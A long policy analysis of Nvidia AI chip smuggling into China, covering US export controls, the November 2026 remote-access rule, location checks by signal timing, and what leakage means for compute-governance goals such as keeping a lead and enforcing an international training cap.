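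Offshore rental adds capacity too, but Chinese companies can't use all of it for customers at home. ChinaTalk suggests that delays over long distances prevent large-scale training on these chips. A reader disputed this in a comment, arguing that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The objection seems right for inference too, since a signal takes a fraction of a second to travel to Malaysia and back, while a long answer takes many seconds to write. A chatbot that handles Chinese users' messages in Malaysia has to send data out of China, while an app for Indonesian users does not.

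Serving foreign customers from rented chips can thus leave more of the chips in China, including smuggled ones, for Chinese users. The American rule of November 2026 makes this arrangement harder to sustain. Even before the rule took effect, Downing judged that rented Nvidia chips and the weaker chips still legal to sell to China were both running short. A company that loses its rented capacity has to cut back its foreign services or move them onto chips in China.

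## Whether smuggling grows when other routes close, and whether enforcement can cut it

Every public estimate of smuggling covers a period when Chinese companies could also rent banned chips abroad and, most of the time, buy the H20 legally. Renting has become much harder since November 2026. If companies that lose a legal route turn to smugglers, each new restriction loses some of its effect, and smuggling volumes from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to future volumes.

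### The H20 ban of 2025

In May 2025, about a month after Washington restricted the H20, several Chinese distributors began selling B200s to suppliers of data centres that serve AI companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025), a summary of the Financial Times investigation. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025) reports that at least $1 billion of Nvidia AI chips entered China in the three months after the ban. Epoch AI concludes that the ban "incentivized smuggling".

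The ban probably increased smuggling, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. The B200 was new, and the first smuggled units might have reached dealers around May even without the ban. Prosecutors date the first B200 diversions in the Super Micro case to April, and a scheme of that size probably took more than a few weeks to arrange. Better evidence came in July, when black-market demand eased after the government said it would license the H20 again, which the B200's launch can't explain. Still, some of the $1 billion trade during the ban would have happened anyway.

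The smuggled chips in the Financial Times report replaced about 70% of the computing power China lost with the H20. Nvidia's finance chief said that summer that the company might sell up to $5 billion of H20s to China in a quarter. At the prices China had been paying, that is about 420,000 chips, or 62,000 H100e. The smuggled chips come to about 44,000 H100e.

Memory speed matters more for serving users, and smuggling replaced much less of it. If all the smuggled chips were B200s, there were about 18,000 of them. Each reads its memory about twice as fast as an H20, so together they matched the memory speed of some 35,000 H20s, or 8% of what was lost. Reporters surely missed many sales. If they found only a quarter, smugglers brought in almost three times the lost arithmetic speed but only a third of the lost memory speed.

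This is a rough calculation from one quarter, and the $5 billion was an optimistic sales forecast. Still, it suggests that smugglers can respond to a ban within months, and that they are much better at replacing training capacity than inference capacity, because a few expensive chips are easier to move than many cheap ones.

### Beijing closes a route of its own

If bans increase smuggling, legal sales ought to reduce it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the January 2026 rule on the H200 as part of a shift from strict exclusion to "managed access". A Chinese company that can buy H200s legally has less reason to pay a smuggler. But 2026 was not a real test of this, because Beijing kept most of the chips out.

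In July, Beijing was reportedly preparing to allow limited purchases. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that analysts thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal. ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries in August under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that most of them had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

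By November the stock in Hong Kong had reportedly grown to about 600,000 chips, or six full allowances. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but Beijing held them up because it was reluctant to rely more on American technology.

If the report is right, one Chinese import policy has held back nearly as much compute, measured in H100e, as smugglers delivered through 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimate.

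A company that can't import H200s because of Beijing's policy may buy smuggled Blackwells instead, so the policy increases demand for smuggling just as an American ban would. If next year's estimates show a jump in smuggling in 2026, Beijing's policy will be part of the cause. Washington also can't count on licensing weaker chips to draw customers away from smugglers, because Beijing can block the sales.

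### The rule of November 19, 2026

For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this position to advisory opinions from 2009 and 2014. The new rule therefore regulates the chips instead of the rental. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre supplying "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

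"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is about 760 H100s, or a little over 300 B200s. That is roughly a tenth of the cluster that Cunningham estimates could pre-train Kimi K3 in 90 days.

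The limit applies to a data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster explains that sites count as linked if their operator networks them to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. ChinaTalk estimates that 1.03 million H100e are rented. Keeping them under the limit would take more than 1,300 separate sites, and sites that small would be of little use for training large models.

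A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies after it gets its chips needs a licence too. Those already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. BIS says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it will review applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many licences it grants. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, because BIS considers them a lesser threat. But the chips that run them can also train language models, so the exemption will be hard to police unless BIS can find out what a data centre's chips are doing.

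The new licence requirement for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files regular reports. BIS can add more countries, and it threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

Data centres inside the United States may be a gap in the controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, noted in May that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if its parent is foreign, so BIS has few tools to control who rents the chips.

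### Will renters turn to smugglers?

Some Chinese renters will surely turn to smuggling if they lose access to rented chips. The H20 episode showed that Chinese buyers move to the black market when a legal supply disappears, and rental is a much larger supply. ChinaTalk estimates it at 1.03 million H100e. If a quarter of that moved to smuggling within a year, smugglers would have to deliver over 50% more than Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. To replace all of it, they would have to deliver about three times the 2025 amount.

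The rule also creates a new source of chips for them. Data centre owners in South-East Asia who lose their Chinese customers are left with Blackwells already outside the United States. Within days, traders were offering thousands of B300s for resale. Selling these chips to a Chinese buyer would be illegal, but an owner with loans to repay and no tenants has a strong reason to take that risk. Smuggling may therefore rise for several months around the February deadline.

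After that, the rule should make smuggling harder, because rental and smuggling depend on some of the same companies. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, could place large orders for chips because serving Chinese customers was lawful. Its deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A similar company would now need a licence to buy the chips, and a reason other than serving Chinese customers for wanting so many.

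The biggest renters are also not the most likely buyers of smuggled chips. ByteDance has a large foreign business to protect, and many big Chinese technology companies already avoid owning Nvidia hardware for fear of American sanctions. These companies could rent smuggled chips from a smaller company in China, but at a much higher price than they paid in Malaysia.

Closing the rental route has a drawback regardless of the volume of smuggling. Carnegie suggested that leaving it open let the US government see what Chinese technology companies were doing and gave it a way to put pressure on them later. The government loses both when those companies use smuggled servers in China instead.

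Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much is at stake. Strict enforcement doubles the American lead in compute for 2027, from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1, which means that Chinese companies would lose half of their compute if America's stays the same. Suppose that extra smuggling replaces a share r of that loss. The ratio is then

compute ratio = 12 ÷ (1 + r)

| Share of the loss that smugglers replace | American compute relative to Chinese, 2027 |
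| --- | --- |
| None | 12 to 1 |
| A quarter | 9.6 to 1 |
| Half | 8 to 1 |
| All | 6 to 1 |

Even if smuggling replaced half of the loss, the American lead would be a third larger than without the crackdown. Restrictions can work even if they increase smuggling, as long as smugglers replace much less than the restrictions remove.

In Rhodium's other scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers. The ratio then peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls over the next three years. Goujon and Reynolds think both scenarios require closing the smuggling and unregulated rental routes first, since Chinese companies that could get compute that way would have little reason to accept Washington's terms. They think a muddled outcome between the two is most likely, partly because the administration fears Chinese retaliation.

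### What BIS and prosecutors have done

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on abilities they don't themselves provide, such as checking who uses a chip after its sale and detecting diversion through third countries. BIS has to supply these abilities with a small staff. The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 financial year, more than twice the $191 million it had when CNAS studied the problem. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that even this would not fully close the gap, and that the agency's technology is outdated.

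Some of the difficulty of enforcement comes from the rules. BIS knows how many chips an exporter has reported shipping to a customer over time, but it doesn't generally require customers to keep a current inventory, so an inspector who counts the servers in a Malaysian data centre may be unable to tell whether any are missing. Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what a reseller does unless they know that it plans to divert the chips, though they aren't allowed to deliberately avoid finding out. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own, but arresting one requires an indictment from the Justice Department and usually another government's cooperation.

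Despite this, indictments and press investigations had exposed more than ten schemes by October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner. The largest is the $2.5 billion Super Micro case, in which prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the company, including an executive. The defendants allegedly deceived inspectors about equipment that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald still described these claims as allegations in September, so the case should not yet count as proof of how the scheme worked.

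The charges in this case came 11 months after the alleged diversion of B200s began, and American police can't recover servers from Chinese data centres. The main value of such a prosecution is therefore as a deterrent.

The deterrent seems to have worked in 2026. After the charges, black-market supply mostly disappeared and the price of a B300 server jumped. The price kept rising until November, though enforcement was not the only reason. It should have fallen back if other smugglers had quickly replaced the missing supply.

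However, higher prices make smuggling more rewarding for anyone still willing to do it. Assume again that a smuggler loses $1 million on each server that officials catch, and take the gap between Chinese and American prices as a rough measure of the gain. The break-even chance of getting caught has then moved a long way:

| Date | Gain per server | Smuggling pays if the chance of getting caught is below |
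| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | $100,000 | 9% |
| June 2026 | $550,000 | 35% |
| November 2026 | $2 million | 67% |

The later figures overstate any single smuggler's gain, because several middlemen share it and the November price is only an asking price. Still, every successful crackdown raises the reward for the remaining smugglers, so reducing smuggling further takes a greater chance of getting caught or a heavier penalty. Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter of diverted compute is ever discovered.

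Smuggling doesn't necessarily return to its old volume, because the extra reward lasts only while chips are scarce in China. If smugglers brought in enough to satisfy buyers, the price would fall.

### Checking a chip's location by timing its replies

The most promising way to raise the chance of getting caught is to have the chips report where they are. A trusted server near the approved data centre sends a chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay shows how far away it could be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so

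maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it must be within about 300 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Someone can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than physics allows, so a chip can look farther away than it is but not nearer. Ordinary network delays also make chips look farther away, even when nobody is faking a location, so the trusted servers have to be fairly close to the sites they check.

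CSET's researchers compared signal timing with physical inspections, video inspections, inspections of chips sent in by mail, inventory software, satellite positioning and estimates based on network connections. They judged only signal timing and physical inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them. They still want inspectors to follow up on suspicious results.

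Timing works only when a chip is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that it reveals little while chips are in shipping or storage. A boxed B200 can't respond, whether it is in Malaysia or Shenzhen. Regular checks on Megaspeed's chips would have shown that tens of thousands of them weren't responding, perhaps months before auditors went looking for them, but not where they were.

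Timing produces leads, and BIS needs enough investigators to follow them. Feldgoise says timing would also force smugglers to spend money to get around it, which could deter some of them, though exactly how much it would deter them is "unknowable". Timing does nothing about the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China.

Its big advantage is speed. Avellar and Grunewald think exporters could introduce it within about a year, because it uses security features that current chips have. More ambitious ideas, such as hardware that meters how much computing a chip does, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about another four years to spread, according to estimates that Ansari cites.

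The Chip Security Act would require location checks on AI chips, but it had not become law by the end of October 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will have to start again in the next one. BIS may not need to wait for the bill, because it can make location checks a condition of an export licence. Under the November rule, it can attach such conditions to many more licences, including those for the countries where most of the known diversion took place.

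### Negligible, or always adapting?

Sanders of CNAS thinks the United States could cut smuggling to negligible levels if it had the will. According to Chatham House's commentary, though, smugglers are likely to get around any single control. These views conflict less than they seem to, because how well enforcement works depends on the size of the scheme.

Enforcement looks able to stop large smuggling schemes. Two schemes account for nearly 90% of the compute in all known cases, and both depended on companies that could place enormous orders without attracting much scrutiny. The new licence requirements, inventory checks and signal timing all make that harder. Investigators find large schemes more easily than small ones, so the true share of smuggled compute that moves through large schemes is probably well below 90%. But if it is at least half, stopping only the largest schemes would cut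 the total substantially.

Feldgoise says that preventing all smuggling is impossible and that enforcement should aim to break up large rings. If 100 small buyers a year still got 300 B200s each, they would receive 75,000 H100e in total, about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate of the amount smuggled in 2025 and roughly 0.3% of what it expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. That amount would have a negligible effect on the American lead, but it would matter for keeping chips out of weapons laboratories.

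The past three years support the claim that evasion adapts, but they show Washington's slowness just as much. Megaspeed passed to its new Singapore owner three weeks after BIS tightened the rules in 2023, and BIS took until November 2026 to require a licence for chips going to Singapore. A regulator that takes three years to respond can't keep up with smugglers who respond in three weeks, but one that took six months might, because a new front company needs time to find a supplier, borrow money and build a plausible history.

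It is doubtful that BIS will move that fast, because it has to enforce the November rule but apparently did not push for it. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

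The price of a B300 server in China should be an early sign of how well enforcement is working. If it falls back towards the American price after the February deadline, while Beijing still blocks the H200 and demand keeps growing, smugglers will have found new routes. If it stays several times higher, they are still struggling to deliver.

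## What leakage means for reducing AI risk by controlling chips

Some people care about smuggling because they fear that advanced AI could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control, concerns that have little to do with competition between the United States and China. They want governments to be able to slow or stop AI development, and many of them favour compute governance, which means using control over AI chips to influence who can build and run powerful AI, and how. Export controls are the main working example of compute governance, so smuggling is evidence about whether it can work at all.

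### Why chips make a good lever

A finished AI model is a file. The largest ones that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model might never be able to prove to its rivals that no copy remained. A chip, by contrast, can be in only one place, and training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips.

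Chips also come from very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If governments agreed to, they could track every new chip from the factory to a known data centre.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose limiting the computation used in training rather than relying on tests of the finished model. Tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and they come after the model exists, whereas governments can set a limit on computation in advance. They concede that computation is only an indirect guide to danger, and that the limit would have to fall as algorithms improve.

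All of this assumes that someone knows where the chips are. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may have no formal records, which would hide them from investigators who follow payments and supply chains. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to particular companies. They attribute another 1.1 million to China in general, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Smuggled chips usually belong to a front company on paper, so most of them are probably in that last group. At the central estimate of 660,000 H100e, they would make up about a fifth of that group.

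How much leakage matters depends on the goal. Some goals depend on how much compute China has compared with everyone else, so they can be met despite a fairly large leak. Others depend on how many chips are hidden, even if those chips are a tiny share of the total.

### A lead to spend on safety

A developer that is well ahead can pause to test or fix a model and still be first. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would take about six months to catch up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Most later measurements of Chinese models' lag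 fall between four and eight months, so the estimate still looks reasonable.

Smuggling shrinks this lead without removing it. At the end of 2025, the world's AI compute would have been about 17 times China's domestic stock without smuggling. With 660,000 smuggled H100e, it was about 11 times as large. Even with 1.6 million, it would have been 7 times as large, whereas open trade might have reduced the multiple to between 4 and 6.

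It is harder to estimate how many months smuggling took off the American lead. China's domestic compute was about where the world's had been two years earlier, but its best models were only four to eight months behind. If the two lags move in proportion, the six months' worth of compute that China gained from smuggling cut the American lead by one or two months. This crude estimate suggests that most of the lead survived.

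A lead also reduces risk only if someone uses it to slow down. An American company that paused alone would probably lose ground to its American rivals before a Chinese company caught up. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that Washington could control the most advanced AI development through domestic regulation, at least for a while, if strong chip controls preserved the American lead and companies protected their models very well against theft. A thief who copied a leading model would wipe out much of the lead and would need only a few dozen chips to run the model.

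### Slowing wide deployment

Limits on chips also slow the spread of AI through an economy and its security services. They could slow AI research too. Barnett argues that models able to automate AI research could improve algorithms rapidly without a large new training run. A country short of chips could run fewer of these automated researchers.

Controls can still serve this goal despite leaks, as long as smugglers supply much less than users want. At DeepSeek's reported rates, smuggled chips could have served at most a little over half of China's AI use in June 2026 under the central estimate of their number, and that share was falling. If there were 1.6 million, they could have served between three-quarters and all of it, and the controls would have done little to slow deployment at that time.

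Slowing the wide use of AI is much easier than preventing a particular dangerous use. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make this distinction for a future in which AI chips contain tamper-resistant devices that enforce agreed rules. Someone would have to compromise many chips to break rules on developing AI, but only a few to break rules on using it. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could cope with small amounts of unregistered compute but not with large stockpiles, because the most powerful models are probably the most dangerous. This is less reassuring if a modest model can already help with a weapon.

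### Keeping chips from weapons researchers

Chinese military researchers have been buying American chips in very small lots. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which works on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista 2026). (The PLA is China's military.) Per chip, that is more than twice the reported price of a licensed H200, but a university buying only two chips can easily afford it.

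Those two chips were for the management school, but the university's rental contracts look more worrying. Its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, to refine AI models. Another institute at the university rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow, the kind of calculation that aircraft and missile designers need. If each H200 contract covered one server, the rent was about 63,000 yuan a month, or roughly $9,000.

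Beihang University, which is also blacklisted and has close ties to the defence industry, bought four A800s in April. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes a CNN report that at least six blacklisted universities have reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years. Two of them, both known for military ties, did so in the few months before the November report.

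C4ADS searched procurement contracts and found 56 restricted chips. Its September 2026 report says that most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Its fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), says such purchases are hard to spot because buyers often put the chips in large orders covering many products, and the sellers are often regional dealers with no established licence to sell Nvidia's products. The named buyers include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which publishes China's token statistics and bought four A100s. Minzu University, which specialises in ethnic minorities, bought a facial recognition server for a "smart classroom".

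The C4ADS evidence shows that these institutions can get restricted hardware, but it includes little about weapons. One of its examples is a hospital's AI platform. Another is a tender, not yet awarded, for equipment to operate a container terminal remotely. C4ADS considers the tender a concern because the university involved has supplied an institute owned by a state shipbuilder.

Records from the armed forces are stronger evidence. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises a study of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. The A100 appears in 177 of them, more than any other model. A unit of the Cyberspace Force asked for A100-class servers that could run a popular password-cracking program. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 servers for the National University of Defense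 Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015. If each server held eight chips, the cluster would have had almost 3,800 chips.

WireScreen also found that the controls caused failed tenders and shortages among suppliers. It sells data on Chinese companies, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise evasion, which makes its evidence of these problems more convincing. But buyers can avoid some of them by renting chips. The military's logistics force signed a contract for 20 million yuan of computing time on chips that stay in a commercial data centre. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, the price of H800s in one of the contracts that Baptista reviewed, that would pay for about 230 chips running for a year.

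Some of these chips were A800s and H200s that entered China lawfully. American rules still bar blacklisted universities from having them, but American officials can't supervise resales between Chinese companies. For this goal, any lawful sale to China is therefore a possible leak.

Stopping most smuggling wouldn't achieve the goal either. Even if enforcement had stopped 99% of the smuggling in the central estimate, 6,600 H100e would still have arrived, more than a hundred times the 56 chips that C4ADS found. Controls can make large clusters expensive for the military to build, and may delay them, but they almost certainly can't keep every weapons researcher from getting a few dozen good chips.

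### Enforcing a cap on training

An international cap or pause would ban training any model with more than a set amount of computation. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations.

To see what a hidden cluster could do under such a treaty, multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time:

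training compute = chips × operations per second × share of speed achieved × seconds

An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If 10,000 of them achieve 35% of that for 90 days, they do about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly what it took to train GPT-4, which by one estimate used about 25,000 A100s. At the same 35% for 90 days, those chips would do 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The H100 total is also close to Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3, a far better model, so developers can now do much more with the same computation.

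The central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 H100e each. Stopping 90% of that smuggling would still leave enough for six.

Koopmanschap and Barten list the caps in several proposals, and these differ by a factor of a thousand:

| Proposed cap (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Runs that 660,000 H100e could do at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
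| 10²⁴ (Scher and colleagues) | 370 | 1,800 |
| 10²⁵ (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 3,700 | 180 |
| 10²⁷ (two other proposals) | 370,000 | 1 or 2 |

The 370 H100s needed to reach the lowest cap are equivalent to about 150 B200s, fewer than dealers in China sell in one ordinary order. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban any group of chips larger than 16 H100e outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need nearly six years to reach that cap. One eight-chip B200 server, at about 20 H100e, would break the rule. Reaching the highest cap would require most of the smuggled chips to work together on one run, which would be very difficult to arrange in secret.

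Inspectors could look for hidden data centres, but their chances of finding one fall quickly as the sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which satellites can usually see. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100e has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

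These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that inspectors would struggle to find underwater or tightly secured data centres, though suppliers' records of specialised equipment could help. Scher and Thiergart also warn that splitting one training run across several sites might let groups of around 5,000 chips escape notice.

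However, smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from Beijing. Dealers sell them openly, and Chinese customs seems to have recorded many of the servers missing from Malaysia's records. If China signed a treaty and meant to keep it, its officials could probably find a large share of the smuggled chips, but convincing Washington that they had done so would be harder. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, and hundreds of thousands of machines with false paperwork would give American negotiators a specific reason to think so.

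A government that intended to cheat on a treaty would not need smugglers, because it could set aside some of Huawei's output. Ending smuggling would therefore help a treaty but wouldn't be enough to prevent cheating.

A stock of smuggled chips matters less to the American lead each year, but under a cap it becomes more dangerous, because the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues estimate that it falls threefold a year, and Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold. At the lower rate, 10,000 H100s could do two years from now what takes 90,000 today. The draft treaty would restrict research on algorithms partly for this reason.

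Set against Epoch AI's low, central and high volumes, the four goals come out very differently:

| Goal | Measure | 290,000 smuggled | 660,000 smuggled | 1.6 million smuggled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a lead | World compute relative to China's | 13 to 1: holds | 11 to 1: mostly holds | 7 to 1: doubtful |
| Slow wide deployment | Share of China's June 2026 use the chips could serve | 14–25%: holds | 32–56%: partly holds | 77–137%: mostly fails |
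| Deny chips to weapons researchers | H100e that arrive even if enforcement stops 99% | 2,900: fails | 6,600: fails | 16,000: fails |
| Enforce a cap of 10²⁵ | Possible clusters of 10,000 H100s | 29: fails | 66: fails | 160: fails |
| Enforce a cap of 10²⁷ | Runs at once if all the chips work together | Fewer than 1: holds | 1 or 2: doubtful | 4: fails |

These conclusions are judgements, and the ones about a cap describe what the smuggled chips could do if nobody found them. But the conclusions about weapons researchers and a low cap would be the same for any smuggled volume within Epoch AI's interval.

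### An early attempt to draw the line

In *AI chip smuggling into China* (October 2023), Grunewald and Aird set a threshold of 25,000 smuggled chips a year from Nvidia's two latest generations, then the A100 and H100, above which smuggling would "partly void" the restrictions. They called the threshold somewhat arbitrary, but chose it because OpenAI had reportedly used about that many A100s for GPT-4 and because a yearly supply of that size should be able to sustain at least one Chinese AI lab for about five years.

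They thought that if Washington took no specific countermeasures, smugglers who aimed for large quantities could bring in about 5,500 chips in 2025, with a one-in-five chance of more than 25,000. Epoch AI's later median estimate for that year is about 280,000 chips, roughly half of them Blackwells. The Blackwells alone would be more than five times the 25,000 figure.

By that standard, smuggling had partly voided the controls by 2025, and probably by 2024. Smugglers have done enough to keep China in the race, but supporting one lab takes much less than keeping up with the largest American companies. To measure whether the American lead is holding, the threshold would have to rise every year with the size of leading training runs. A threshold of 25,000 was also too high from the start for testing a low cap on training, since 370 H100s would be enough to break the strictest proposal.

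### How soon dangerous AI might arrive

Delay is worth more if the dangerous period is close. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that if superintelligence were only a few years away and needed the best chips, holding China back for those years could give the United States a permanent advantage. If superintelligence were far off, the essay argues, the controls would mostly cost American companies sales and help Chinese chipmakers. According to the essay, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that Washington should tighten the controls "to the limits of enforceability" if AI is heading towards superintelligence.

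The essay, published in February, concluded that Washington should loosen the controls because AI progress seemed to have reached a plateau. That premise has not held up, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months later and progress has continued. The essay's conditional argument still stands, but it now supports tighter controls.

A simple calculation shows how smuggling affects the choice. Let B be the benefit of the controls if dangerous AI arrives while they still work, C their cost if it doesn't, and p the probability that it does. The controls are worth keeping if

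p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C).

If the benefit of the controls is nine times their cost (an invented ratio), they are worthwhile for anyone who puts the probability of dangerous AI within a few years above 10%. If smuggling halves the benefit, the threshold rises to about 18%. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years would still want the controls, and someone who thinks it is decades away probably wouldn't have wanted them even without smuggling. Smuggling matters most to people whose estimates fall in between.

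Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI will be able to automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic forecast, Huawei's output stays well below Nvidia's current output before 2030. The controls could therefore still limit China's compute if such AI arrives early in that range, but probably much less if it arrives late.

People who want a pause would also conclude from short timelines that delay makes an agreement harder to enforce. Every year without one adds to the number of chips that inspectors would have to find and lowers the number that a cheater would need. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, even if they have no plans to restrain AI yet.

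### Do the controls feed a race?

Export controls could also make dangerous AI more likely. American officials have said openly that they want the largest possible lead over China. Beijing could reasonably conclude that any American proposal for a joint limit is meant to freeze that lead, and respond by building its own chips and developing its own models faster. On this view, the controls gain a few months of delay but undermine the trust that a treaty would need.

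They could also damage the supply chain that makes compute governance possible. Barnett notes that tracking new chips is practical because few factories make them, and that tracking would become much harder if production spread. A Chinese industry with its own memory and chipmaking equipment would be a second supply chain, largely outside the reach of American law.

Scher and Thiergart give a partial reply, which is that export controls concentrate AI compute in fewer countries and so reduce the number of governments whose cooperation a treaty depends on. That matters because an agreement between the US and China alone would not last. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest country to catch up within a couple of years unless the two powers enforced the limits worldwide. But this argument doesn't apply to China, whose agreement would be essential with or without the controls.

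A second reply is that China had reasons to want its own chip industry before 2022, so dropping the controls would not end the race. The controls may also increase Beijing's interest in a cap, since the country that is behind gains more when everyone stops. By the same reasoning, they make Washington less willing to accept one, because it has more to give up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the costs of their proposal.

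MIRI researchers wrote three of the works used here, including the two most relevant to the reply, and the institute wants a treaty. MIRI's claim that concentration helps is sound within limits, but smuggling weakens it. A chip smuggled from a large, known data centre in Malaysia to a small site in China leaves a country whose government has cooperated with American investigators for one where they can barely inspect anything.
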